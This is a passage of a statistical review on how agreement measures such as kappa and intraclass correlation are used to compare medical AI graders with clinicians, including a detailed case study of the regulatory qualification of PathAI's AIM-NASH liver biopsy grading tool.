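Many studies compare the AI with a panel's consensus but compare the clinicians with one another in pairs. This favours the AI. Clinicians' individual errors partly cancel out in a consensus or an average, so any competent grader will agree with it more closely than with a single clinician.

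Suppose the scores of any two clinicians have a correlation of ρ, and another clinician of the same standard is compared with the average of k of them. The expected correlation is

correlation with the average = ρ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Setting each clinician's standard deviation to 1 makes the covariance between the new clinician's score and the average equal to ρ, and the variance of the average equal to (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the formula. The table uses a ρ of 0.60.

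| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| One clinician with another | 0.60 |
| A new clinician with the average of three | 0.70 |
| A new clinician with the average of five | 0.73 |
| A new clinician with the average of a very large panel | 0.77 |
| A member of a panel of three with the panel's average | 0.86 |

If three clinicians have a correlation of 0.60 with one another, an AI with a correlation of 0.70 with their average may therefore be no better than they are. An AI with a correlation of 0.60 with the average would appear to equal them, but its average correlation with the individual clinicians would be only 0.51.

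The formula assumes that all graders' scores have the same spread and that every pair of graders has the same correlation. It does not require independent errors, but errors that clinicians share raise ρ just as shared correct answers do. The formula is approximate for kappa. For example, clinicians with a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 99% and independent errors have a kappa of 0.65 with one another at a prevalence of 11.6%. A fourth such clinician would have a kappa of 0.73 with the majority vote of three others, while the formula gives 0.74.

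*Utilizing a domain-specific large language model for LI-RADS v2018 categorization* reports that five radiologists who read MRI reports and sorted liver findings by the likelihood of cancer had a kappa of 0.74 among themselves. Kappa with the consensus was 0.82 and 0.86 for two independent readers and 0.54 for the AI. Comparing the AI's kappa with 0.74, instead of with the two readers' kappas, would understate how far the AI was behind.

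The same mismatch can arise with correlations. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used the average of three experts' readings as the reference for an AI that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The researchers calculated intraclass correlations among the three experts and between the AI and the average. Comparing the two results would give the AI an advantage.

A comparison can also be unfair to the AI if the clinicians helped to make the reference standard. In the Indian retinopathy study by Nunez do Rio and colleagues, the first and second graders' kappa with each other was 0.60 for referable disease. Their kappas with the final grades were 0.66 and 0.84, partly because any grade they agreed on became final. The AI's kappa of 0.47 was lower than all of these, but the graders also had the advantage of seeing several photographs of each eye, while the AI used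 only those centred on the macula.

### Fair comparisons

One fair design is to compare both the AI and the clinicians with the same independent panel, as Krause and colleagues did in the retinal study. The panel should not include any of the clinicians being compared, and the AI should not have learned from the panel's grades.

Even in a fair comparison, the result depends on which clinicians take part. *Deep learning assessment compared to radiologist reporting for metastatic spinal cord compression* tested an AI that grades pressure on the spinal cord from cancer. On scans from another hospital, the AI's kappa was 0.84, while four radiologists scored 0.90, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.72. The AI was close to the radiologists' average of 0.85 but scored lower than three of the four.

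Without a separate panel, researchers can leave out one clinician at a time. With three clinicians, they compare the first with the average of the other two, compare the AI with that same average, and repeat this for the second and third. If ρ is 0.60, a clinician and an equally good AI would each be expected to correlate at 0.67 with the average of two others.

Researchers can also measure all agreement between pairs of graders. *Phase-adaptive automated whole-liver quantification of signal intensity-derived liver indices* compared two radiologists and a program on five measurements from liver scans. The intraclass correlation was 0.960 to 0.989 between the radiologists and 0.936 to 0.977 between the program and either radiologist. The study had only 50 patients, and for one measurement, the 95% confidence interval for the program's agreement with a radiologist ran from 0.69 to 0.98. The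 program could therefore be almost as consistent with the radiologists as they were with each other, or much less so.

### Non-inferiority margins

Some researchers treat finding no statistically significant difference as evidence that an AI matches clinicians. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* tested a program for detecting rectal cancer that has grown into nearby veins. It reports no significant difference between the AI's agreement with senior radiologists and mid-level radiologists' agreement with those seniors (p = 0.074). But the AI's kappas had standard errors of about 0.045. If the other kappas were equally imprecise and the estimates were independent, a study of this size would miss a true difference of 0.1 in kappa more often than not.

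A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the AI's shortfall is smaller than a margin set in advance, the largest shortfall researchers would accept. They calculate a confidence interval for the shortfall, and the AI passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Suppose two clinicians agree on 80% of images, an AI and a clinician agree on 78%, and the margin is five percentage points. If the interval for the shortfall runs from −2 to 6 points, the AI fails. If a larger study narrows it to between 0.5 and 3.5 points, the AI passes, even though it is probably slightly worse. *Hypothesis Testing in Noninferiority and Equivalence MRMC ROC Studies* adapts the usual test for a difference in studies with several readers to test for non-inferiority.

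The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and researchers often have little to base it on. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, used a margin of 3° that its authors had agreed among themselves. They set it in advance, so at least they couldn't choose one to suit the results.

A strict margin doesn't help if the clinicians used for comparison agree poorly with one another. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists looked for mistakes in written reports, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. One AI model, given no examples to learn from, had kappas of 0.42 to 0.57 with the radiologists. Those values are within the radiologists' range, but a kappa barely above chance would be too.

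The comparison also depends on how experienced the humans are. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) tested language models that extract facts from reports of stroke procedures. Doctors and medical students reviewed a sample of the cases in which the best model and hospital staff disagreed. The model was more accurate than the staff on seven of eight items, but the staff had no formal clinical training, and the model only matched junior medical students. Because the reviewers saw only disagreements, they could not find errors that the model and the staff shared.

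### Interchangeability

Radiologists face a similar problem when a faster scan might replace a standard one and surgery cannot show which is right. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, warn against relying on correlation, kappa or the lack of a significant difference. They recommend testing whether the two methods are interchangeable, meaning that a patient would get much the same result from either.

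Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, distinguish this from replacement, for which a new test only has to be as accurate as the old one across a whole group of patients. Two tests can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many individuals. For graded results, the interchangeability test has four steps:

1. Obtain at least two readings of each patient with the standard method, from different readers or from one reader on different occasions.
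2. Obtain a reading of the same patients with the new method.
3. Subtract the rate at which the new and standard readings agree from the rate at which two standard readings agree. The result is the individual equivalence index.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the index and check that its upper limit is below a margin fixed in advance.

Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) carried out the third and fourth steps in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*. They counted two readings as agreeing only if they were identical, then drew 1,000 random samples of patients from their data and recalculated the index for each sample to obtain the interval.

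Obuchowski and colleagues applied the test to a semi-automated program that measures the aorta so that doctors can choose a replacement heart valve. An expert's two manual measurements led to the same valve size in 103 of 109 patients, or 94.5%. A manual and a semi-automated measurement led to the same size 87.6% of the time. The index is the difference, 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.2. Using the program would mean about seven more changes of valve size per 100 patients than repeating the manual measurement, which the 87.6% agreement doesn't show on its own.

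For continuous scores, the index is the average squared difference between a new and a standard reading, minus the average squared difference between two standard readings. If the errors are independent, this equals

index = (difference in means)² + new method's error variance − standard method's error variance

A very consistent AI can therefore pass despite being biased. If the standard deviation of errors is 4 points for clinicians and 2 points for the AI, the AI could score every patient 3.4 points too high and the index would still be slightly below zero. If treatment starts at a fixed score, some patients would then get treatment they do not need. Omoumi and Obuchowski say that the types of disagreement should be similar as well as their frequency, but a single index cannot show this.

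Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, used a version of the index to test an AI that measures ultrasound scans of the heart. They compared the AI with three experienced readers on 602 scans and divided the index by the disagreement among the readers. The margin was 0.25, which means that the AI and a reader disagree 25% more than two readers do. For all 23 measurements, the estimate was below zero and the upper confidence limit was below 0.25.

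The AI was therefore closer to the readers than they were to one another, but this may be partly because the readers chose different heartbeats or videos to measure. The AI also gave no measurement for some scans, including 31% of those on which all three readers had measured the speed of blood leaking through one valve. Where readers agree poorly, the benchmark is easy to meet. The readers' intraclass correlation was only 0.50 for deceleration time, which describes how quickly the flow of blood into the heart slows. The AI met the benchmark for that measurement even though its limits of agreement with the readers were −77 to 99 milliseconds.

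The benchmark also depends on where the human measurements come from. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography* used the same coefficient, but its human readings came from routine clinical reports and a specialist laboratory. If the routine reports are less consistent than the laboratory's, including them lowers the level of agreement the AI has to match.

### The alternative annotator test

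Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a similar test for language models that label text or images in place of people. It needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one grader. For each image, calculate how well that grader matches the remaining ones, and how well the AI matches them.
2. Find the share of images on which the AI does at least as well as the omitted grader, and the share on which the grader does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both shares.
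3. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the grader's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every grader, with a statistical correction for making several comparisons.
5. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the graders.

The margin allows for an AI costing less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled graders and 0.10 for crowd workers. Suppose the AI matches the other graders better than one expert does on 15 of 100 images, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The AI then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of images, and the expert does at least as well as the AI on 85%. The AI wins with a margin of 0.20 (p = 0.007), even though the expert was better more often, but not with a margin of 0.10 (p = 0.20).

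The margin is therefore most generous when the AI is compared with the best graders, because they are expensive. That may suit a researcher who needs thousands of labels, but it is hard to justify for grades that decide a patient's treatment. Calderon and colleagues accept that the margin should also reflect the consequences of mistakes, and that high-stakes uses may need a stricter pass mark.

One of their ten datasets contains images of skin lesions, which six skilled annotators had scored for five features linked to melanoma. Two of the four AI models they tested passed. Gemini-1.5-Pro won against all six annotators, although its correlation with human scores (0.73) was lower than the annotators' average correlation with one another (0.77). The models did well on colour but had trouble with shape, such as an irregular border, so even those that passed overall were weak on some features.

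Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible AI under their test always predicts the graders' majority vote, or their average if the scores are continuous. Such an AI scores at least as well as every grader on every image. An AI that correctly finds a lesion most of the graders missed scores lower for doing so.

The original test requires each grader to label many of the same images. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each image, it draws three human grades at random, replaces one with the AI's grade and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the AI passes if the disagreement, 1 minus alpha, rises by significantly less than 10%. If alpha is 0.60 among people, it can fall as far as 0.56 when the AI's grades are included. One of the three pairs of grades on each image is still between two people, so the AI's own agreement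 with people could be as low as about 0.54.

Some evidence suggests that passing this test goes with accuracy. Omar and colleagues knew the correct labels for one set of photographs of everyday objects and animals. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people labelled 94% of those photographs correctly, which is a much better benchmark than clinicians provide for many medical images. Omar and colleagues also found that when human agreement is very low, with an alpha below 0.1, the margin becomes so wide that even random answers can pass. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Duggan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.18 between individual radiologists for lung nodules, which is below that limit.

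### Scores relative to physicians' agreement

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) expresses the comparison with clinicians as a ratio. The study used 360 written dialogues between a patient and a doctor, so it covers diagnosis from text, not images. Seven resident physicians and eight language models each listed three possible diagnoses for every dialogue. A separate program checked whether differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing, and was 98% accurate.

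The average score divides the mean agreement between the AI and each physician by the mean agreement between pairs of physicians. A score above 1 means the AI agrees with physicians more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, with 1.15 for the first diagnosis and 1.16 for sharing at least one of three diagnoses. The comparison is fair because both means measure agreement between two raters at a time.

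The optimistic score is much easier to pass. It divides the AI's highest agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians. Suppose agreement between physicians ranges from 40% to 70%, and the AI's agreement with them ranges from 25% to 42%. The optimistic score is 42 / 40 = 1.05, even though the AI agrees with most physicians far less than they agree with one another. Kopanichuk and colleagues treat a score above 1 as showing that a model deserves a place among the experts. All eight models passed on the first diagnosis, including three with an average score of only 0.88. Adding physicians can only make this test easier, because a new physician may agree with the AI more than the others do, or agree with another physician less than any existing pair does.

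Kopanichuk and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, and the values between DeepSeek-V3 and the physicians overlapped completely with those between pairs of physicians. They conclude that kappa cannot distinguish between models well enough. Another explanation is that the model's answers were about as close to a physician's as another physician's would be, and that the data do not support a finer ranking.

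An average score above 1 also does not show that a model is more accurate than the physicians. If its answers are close to the group's typical answer, it will agree with individual physicians more than they agree with one another, even if that typical answer is wrong. In half of the dialogues, the person playing the patient knew which disease the scenario described. Scoring everyone against that disease would have tested accuracy directly, but the study used the physicians' diagnoses as its reference.

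### Shared errors and rare diseases

An AI that passes a fair test can replace a clinician on that panel without making the grades much less consistent. Passing does not show that the grades are correct, because all of these tests give an AI a better score for sharing the clinicians' errors. If every clinician made the same errors, an AI that copied them would pass, while one that graded every image correctly could fail.

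A real AI may have failed in this way. *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks* reports a kappa of 0.67 between two radiologists but only 0.28 to 0.41 between the AI and either of them, so the AI fell well short of the human level of agreement. Its AUC, however, was 0.86, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the radiologists. The confidence intervals overlap, so the AI may not be more accurate, but its low agreement with the radiologists was not evidence that it was less accurate.

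Passing is also weak evidence that an AI can detect rare, dangerous conditions. Only 16 of the 1,813 images in the retinal study showed proliferative disease. If the algorithm had graded all 16 as healthy, its exact agreement with the specialists would have fallen from 85.8% to 85.2%, well within a margin of five percentage points. Quadratic kappa would have dropped more, from 0.84 to 0.73, because it penalises large errors heavily. A sample of 100 images is often enough for the alternative annotator test, but a random 100 from this study would contain about one case of proliferative disease.

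## How was kappa used to qualify an AI tool for grading liver biopsies?

In 2025, regulators in Europe and the United States accepted PathAI's AI grader, AIM-NASH, for use in drug trials. Weighted kappas were a large part of the evidence. The program grades liver biopsies from patients with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Doctors called the disease non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) until 2023, and PathAI has since renamed the program AIM-MASH.

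The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, qualified the program in February 2025. According to EMA's announcement, the agency can now accept evidence generated with the program as scientifically valid when companies apply for approval of new drugs. The FDA also qualified it in December 2025. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the validation studies and the regulator's doubts about them.

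### What the program grades and what a pathologist can change

AIM-NASH uses the same four scales as pathologists.

| Feature | Grades | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0–3 | Fat in the liver |
| Lobular inflammation | 0–3 | Clusters of inflammatory cells |
| Ballooning | 0–2 | Swollen, damaged liver cells |
| Fibrosis | 0–4 | Scarring, from none (0) to cirrhosis (4) |

The first three grades add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Many trials admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4 and stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. After treatment, pathologists grade a second biopsy. The treatment may count as successful for a patient if fibrosis has fallen by at least one stage and the activity score has not worsened. Another common measure is resolution of MASH, which means no ballooning and little or no inflammation. A difference of one grade can therefore decide whether a patient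 enters a trial or whether the drug appears to have worked.

The program first marks features such as fat and scar tissue on a scanned slide, then converts their pattern into grades. PathAI trained the grading step on scores from ten pathologists. During training, the program estimated how far each pathologist tended to grade too high or too low, and it leaves out these tendencies when it grades new slides.

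A pathologist checks the slide and reviews each grade, but can't change a grade over a difference of one step. If the pathologist disagrees by two steps or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide and they can replace the grade. EMA says the rule is meant to reduce individual bias. In the clinical validation, pathologists disagreed with the program by one step in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two steps in fewer than 2%, so nearly all the final grades were the program's.

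The rule also makes pathologists who use the program look very consistent. On 79 slides that several of them reviewed, kappa between any two was at least 0.91 for every feature. Without the program, kappas between pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.74. The assisted pathologists had all seen the same grades and could rarely change them, so their high agreement does not show that they would have agreed independently.

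### How consistent are pathologists and the program?

Disagreement among pathologists was the main reason for developing AIM-NASH. The table compares how often two unassisted pathologists chose the same grade with how often AIM-NASH gave the same grade when three laboratories scanned the same slides. It also includes figures that EMA cites from a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, in which pathologists graded the same biopsies twice.

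| Feature | Two pathologists | Same pathologist, two readings | AIM-NASH, scans from different laboratories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steatosis | 70% | 72% | 86% |
| Lobular inflammation | 45% | 55% | 85% |
| Ballooning | 56% | 70% | 91% |
| Fibrosis | 62% | 72% | 87% |

The program is a single grader, so it is fairer to compare it with repeat readings by one pathologist. The program was still more consistent. PathAI had aimed to show agreement significantly above 85% between laboratories, but achieved this only for ballooning. When one scanner scanned the slides on three different days, agreement was 93% to 96%. These figures measure reliability and don't show whether the grades were accurate.

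### Early tests against a consensus

Before the main validation, PathAI tested the program on biopsies not used for training. Three pathologists graded each slide. The company compared the program's grades with the pathologists' consensus, but compared the pathologists with one another in pairs. This kind of comparison favours the AI.

The table shows linear kappas from PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2024), a written reply to the EMA. The "expected" columns use the panel formula to estimate how well a fourth pathologist of the same standard would agree with the average of the other three.

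| Feature | First test: AI with consensus | Pathologists in pairs | Expected | Second test: AI with consensus | Pathologists in pairs | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steatosis | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Ballooning | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Fibrosis | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

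The program's kappa was higher than the pathologists' in all eight comparisons, and EMA repeats this finding for the first test. But the program's kappa was above the expected value in four comparisons and below it in the other four. For fibrosis, it was slightly below in both tests. The program's clearest advantage over the expected value was for inflammation in the first test, but its kappa for inflammation was below the expected value in the second.

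This is only a rough check, because the formula is approximate for kappa and most of the differences are within the statistical uncertainty. The results are about what one would expect from a program that grades as well as one ordinary pathologist.

The pass mark was also lenient, because the lower confidence limit of the program's kappa could be up to 0.1 below the average for pairs of pathologists. For fibrosis in the second test, a lower limit of 0.55 would have been enough, although another pathologist could expect a kappa of about 0.74. EMA notes that PathAI had not documented the pass mark before the first test.

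### The clinical validation

*Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the later clinical validation, which avoided this problem by comparing both assisted and unassisted pathologists against the same reference grades. PathAI funded the study and employed many of its authors.

The company collected about 1,500 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Two panels, each with two main readers and a third to break ties, supplied the reference grades. The third reader graded disputed slides without seeing the others' grades. If all three chose different grades, they discussed the slide. Eight other pathologists graded slides without AIM-NASH, the AI tool, with at least three grading each slide. Six pathologists used AIM-NASH, and each slide received one final assisted grade.

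EMA reports the following linear kappas with the panels' grades.

| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Without AIM-NASH | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The non-inferiority margin was 0.1, so the assisted grades passed on all four features. They were also superior for inflammation and ballooning, because both intervals were entirely above zero. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), reaches the same conclusions.

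PathAI gave two reasons for the margin. It is half the width of the bands that researchers use to describe kappa in words, and it is similar to the variation in kappa between different pairs of pathologists. Neither reason shows how much harm a shortfall of 0.1 would do. For fibrosis, that shortfall would mean about 11 more one-stage disagreements per 100 biopsies. The confidence interval rules out more than about three extra disagreements per 100, so this result would have passed a much stricter test.

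The program alone did almost as well, with kappas of 0.68, 0.42, 0.56 and 0.64. The pathologists' review therefore added little to agreement with the panels, as expected from the two-step rule. But different people graded with and without the program, so better readers could account for some of the gains. In a small subset of slides that the same pathologist graded both ways, agreement on inflammation was still clearly higher with the program, while agreement on steatosis and fibrosis hardly changed.

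The program's advantage for inflammation depends partly on how poorly the unassisted pathologists did. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the kappa for inflammation was 0.41 for the program and 0.40 for the unassisted pathologists. In the clinical validation, the program's kappa was almost the same, but the pathologists' had fallen to 0.30. When EMA asked why, PathAI pointed to differences between the datasets and argued that the unassisted pathologists' results for fibrosis had not dropped much. EMA accepted this, although figures for fibrosis do not explain a fall in agreement on inflammation. The result for ballooning is more convincing because the program was ahead by a similar amount in both studies.

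Assisted grading also agreed better with the panels on two combinations of grades that matter in trials. For an activity score of at least 4 with at least 1 for each feature, kappa was 0.63 with the program and 0.51 without it. For resolution of MASH, kappa was 0.53 with the program and 0.37 without it.

### One pathologist with AI against a panel

EMA considered AIM-NASH's agreement with the panels more important than an advantage over individual pathologists, because in trials the program and one pathologist would take over the work of three pathologists.

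PathAI responded with another analysis. For each slide, it took the unassisted pathologists' most common grade or, if all their grades differed, the median. This created a second human panel to compare with the reference panel, whose grades PathAI combined in the same way. Pulaski and colleagues report these kappas.

| Feature | Assisted pathologist with reference panel | Second human panel with reference panel |
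|---|---:|---:|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The second human panel agreed with the reference panel better than AIM-NASH did on steatosis and fibrosis. Pulaski and colleagues still conclude that AIM-NASH was non-inferior for all four features and could replace the current consensus method.

For fibrosis, the evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two kappas differ by 0.07, but the paper gives the difference as −0.09. In the main comparison, the confidence interval extended about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. An equally wide interval for fibrosis would reach or pass the margin of −0.1. EMA called the analysis exploratory and found it reassuring overall, but noted that the program's results were somewhat lower.

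### A mix-up over weights

EMA also asked why the kappas were lower than some that liver pathologists had achieved before. For fibrosis, Kleiner and colleagues had reported kappas of 0.84 in 2005 and 0.75 in 2019, compared with 0.65 for the assisted grades. Davison and colleagues had found only 0.48. A 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues compared two panels of three pathologists and reported kappas with both linear and quadratic weights.

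PathAI first told EMA that the Kleiner studies had used linear weights, like its own validation. That would have meant that the figures were directly comparable and that Sanyal and colleagues had wrongly labelled the Kleiner results as quadratic. EMA noticed the conflict and in January 2024 asked for a written statement from the studies' authors. PathAI then corrected itself, explaining that the information it had received in 2020 from the authors and their data centre was wrong and that the Kleiner studies had used quadratic weights.

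The table shows the published kappas with the corrected labels.

| Comparison | Weights | Steatosis | Lobular inflammation | Ballooning | Fibrosis |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kleiner 2005, individuals | Quadratic | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Kleiner 2019, individuals | Quadratic | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Sanyal 2021, two panels | Quadratic | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Sanyal 2021, two panels | Linear | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
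| Davison 2020, individuals | Linear | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| AIM-NASH-assisted, with panel | Linear | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

We can calculate how the weights affect AIM-NASH's own result from a confusion matrix for fibrosis in PathAI's reply. Its rows are the assisted grades and its columns are the panels' stages.

| Assisted grade | Panel: 0 | Panel: 1 | Panel: 2 | Panel: 3 | Panel: 4 | Total |
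|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | **10** | 34 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | **59** | 70 | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| 2 | 1 | 62 | **177** | 55 | 1 | 296 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 128 | **444** | 61 | 648 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 54 | **242** | 297 |
| Total | 12 | 170 | 384 | 559 | 304 | 1,429 |

The grades match for 932 of the 1,429 biopsies (65%). Another 465 are one stage apart and 32 are two stages apart. With linear weights, the observed penalty is 465 + 2 × 32 = 529 and the penalty expected by chance is 1,526, so kappa is 1 − 529 / 1,526 = 0.65. With quadratic weights, the observed penalty is 465 + 4 × 32 = 593 and the penalty expected by chance is 2,808, so kappa is 0.79. Unweighted kappa is 0.51.

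The assisted grades therefore have a kappa of 0.79 for fibrosis when measured in the same way as the Kleiner studies, which found 0.75 and 0.84. The original mistake made PathAI's program look worse than it was. However, 0.79 does not show that AIM-NASH matches those pathologists, because the Kleiner figures are averages for pairs of individuals, while the program's figure is for agreement with a panel. By the panel formula, pathologists with a kappa of 0.75 between pairs would have a kappa of about 0.82 with the average grade of three pathologists. The studies also used different biopsies.

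EMA adopted its opinion 13 months after the correction, but the opinion still gives the first explanation. It describes the Kleiner kappas as linear and finds that AIM-NASH has a relevant disadvantage on fibrosis and steatosis. The mistake did not affect the main validation, which used linear weights for both assisted and unassisted grades.

### Results for each stage of fibrosis

The overall kappas for fibrosis were almost identical with and without the program, but the errors differed. EMA asked PathAI for separate results for each stage. The table gives positive and negative percent agreement with the panel, with each stage in turn counted as the positive result.

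| Panel's stage | Positive agreement: assisted | Positive agreement: unassisted | Negative agreement: assisted | Negative agreement: unassisted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 83.3% | 60.7% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 34.7% | 60.0% | 93.9% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 46.1% | 49.3% | 88.6% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 74.9% | 95.1% | 94.4% |

Assisted pathologists recognised only about a third of the panel's stage 1 biopsies, while unassisted pathologists recognised 60%. Assisted pathologists did better at stage 3, but partly because they used that stage more often, assigning it to 648 biopsies compared with the panel's 559. So they were also more likely to call a biopsy stage 3 when the panel had not.

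Overall agreement hides the problem at stage 1. In judging whether a biopsy was stage 1, assisted pathologists agreed with the panel 86.8% of the time and unassisted pathologists 83.7%. The assisted group scored higher because it chose stage 1 less often and most biopsies were not at that stage.

PathAI replied that the study was too small for reliable results at each stage. It also argued that the panel's grades vary, so positive agreement is not the same as true sensitivity, and that kappa and overall agreement should be the main measures of accuracy. The second point is fair, since another panel might have drawn the line between stages 1 and 2 elsewhere. But the small sample does not explain the result at stage 1, where the difference was 25.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 18.0 to 33.6. EMA wrote that it remained debatable whether the pattern was due to chance, but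 chance is unlikely to produce an interval so far from zero.

The mix of training slides may have contributed. Only 13% of the slides used to train the fibrosis grading were at stage 1, while 68% were at stage 3 or 4. PathAI gave slides from rare stages extra weight during training, but this may not have been enough.

### Who would enter a trial?

The totals look reassuring for a trial that admits only patients at stage 2 or 3, because the panel placed 943 biopsies at those stages and the assisted pathologists placed 944. PathAI used these figures to answer EMA's concern that the program might reduce the number of eligible patients.

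However, only 804 biopsies were in both groups. The assisted grades would have admitted 140 that the panel would have excluded, including 77 at stage 1 and 62 with cirrhosis, and excluded 139 that the panel would have admitted. The panel would therefore have excluded about 15% of the biopsies accepted with the program's help.

Unassisted pathologists also made many such errors. Assisted pathologists recognised about nine percentage points more of the eligible biopsies than unassisted pathologists did, but correctly excluded about nine points fewer of the ineligible ones. Kappa for eligibility was 0.57 with the program and 0.52 without it. Kappa for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest was 0.50 with the program and 0.54 without it. The confidence interval for that difference extended to −0.129, so the assisted grades did not meet the 0.1 margin for this distinction.

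### Would the program detect a response to treatment?

A trial also has to measure whether fibrosis has improved, and an improvement of one stage is enough for a patient to count as a success. The same one-stage error in both biopsies might cancel out, but an error in only one of them could create a false improvement or hide a real one. Under the two-step rule, the pathologist can't correct such an error.

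PathAI examined pairs of biopsies from 353 patients in two trials. According to the panels, fibrosis improved in 21.2% of patients. With AI assistance, the figure was 24.4%, the same as the average for unassisted pathologists. The company concluded that the differences in staging had no noticeable effect on response rates.

Graders can report similar rates of improvement while identifying different patients as improved. The assisted grades agreed with the panels on whether a patient had improved in 77.7% of cases, but a grader who reported no improvement in anyone would have agreed in 78.8%. Kappa for the assisted grades, calculated from the published percentages, was about 0.37. The panels found improvement in only about half of the patients whom the assisted grades counted as improved. Unassisted pathologists agreed with the panels only slightly more often, in 79.2% of cases on average,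 so the low agreement is a weakness of biopsy grading in general, not just of AIM-NASH.

PathAI also looked at patients whom the panel placed at stage 1 but the assisted pathologists placed at stage 2. In this group, the program found every improvement that the panel saw, plus others. This is weak reassurance, because a patient who starts at a higher stage has more room to improve.

Further evidence came from repeat analyses of completed trials, in which the program graded biopsies without a pathologist's review. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, AIM-NASH's grades showed the activity score falling by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% in the central pathologist's grades. The difference between treatment and placebo was statistically significant with either set of grades. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, the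 program's grades showed a significant effect, but the central pathologist's did not.

EMA considered these analyses reassuring because using the program raised some response rates and lowered others, with no sign of a consistent bias. The analyses also show that the program can detect a difference between groups of patients. But the extra significant result for pegbelfermin does not show that the program was more accurate than the pathologist, because nobody knows whether the drug's effect was real.

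### What the regulators concluded

The EMA accepted PathAI's explanations and concluded that grading with AIM-NASH was at least as consistent as manual grading, and better for some features. Companies can use the program with a single central pathologist, both to select patients for phase 2 and 3 trials and to measure results.

FDA (2025) described the evidence more cautiously. It based its decision on studies in which assisted pathologists' agreement with an expert consensus was "similar" to that of individual pathologists. It emphasised that pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation, although in the validation they could not change a grade if they disagreed with it by only one step.

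Pathologists assisted by the program agreed with the panels about as well as individual pathologists did on steatosis and fibrosis, and better on ballooning and inflammation. On steatosis and fibrosis, a second human panel agreed with the reference panel better than the assisted pathologists did. The validation therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in PathAI's (2025) announcement of the FDA's decision, which called the program "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". These comparisons are all between grades, so they don't show which grader better predicts patient outcomes.

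EMA's qualification covers only the current, locked version of the program and slides from one model of scanner. It does not cover judging whether patients have developed cirrhosis as the final outcome of a trial. PathAI has agreed to collect more cases at fibrosis stages 0 and 1 and to monitor how often pathologists disagree with the program by one or two steps. EMA also advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the program's original grades for slides where pathologists overruled it.

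## What should a validation study provide besides agreement?

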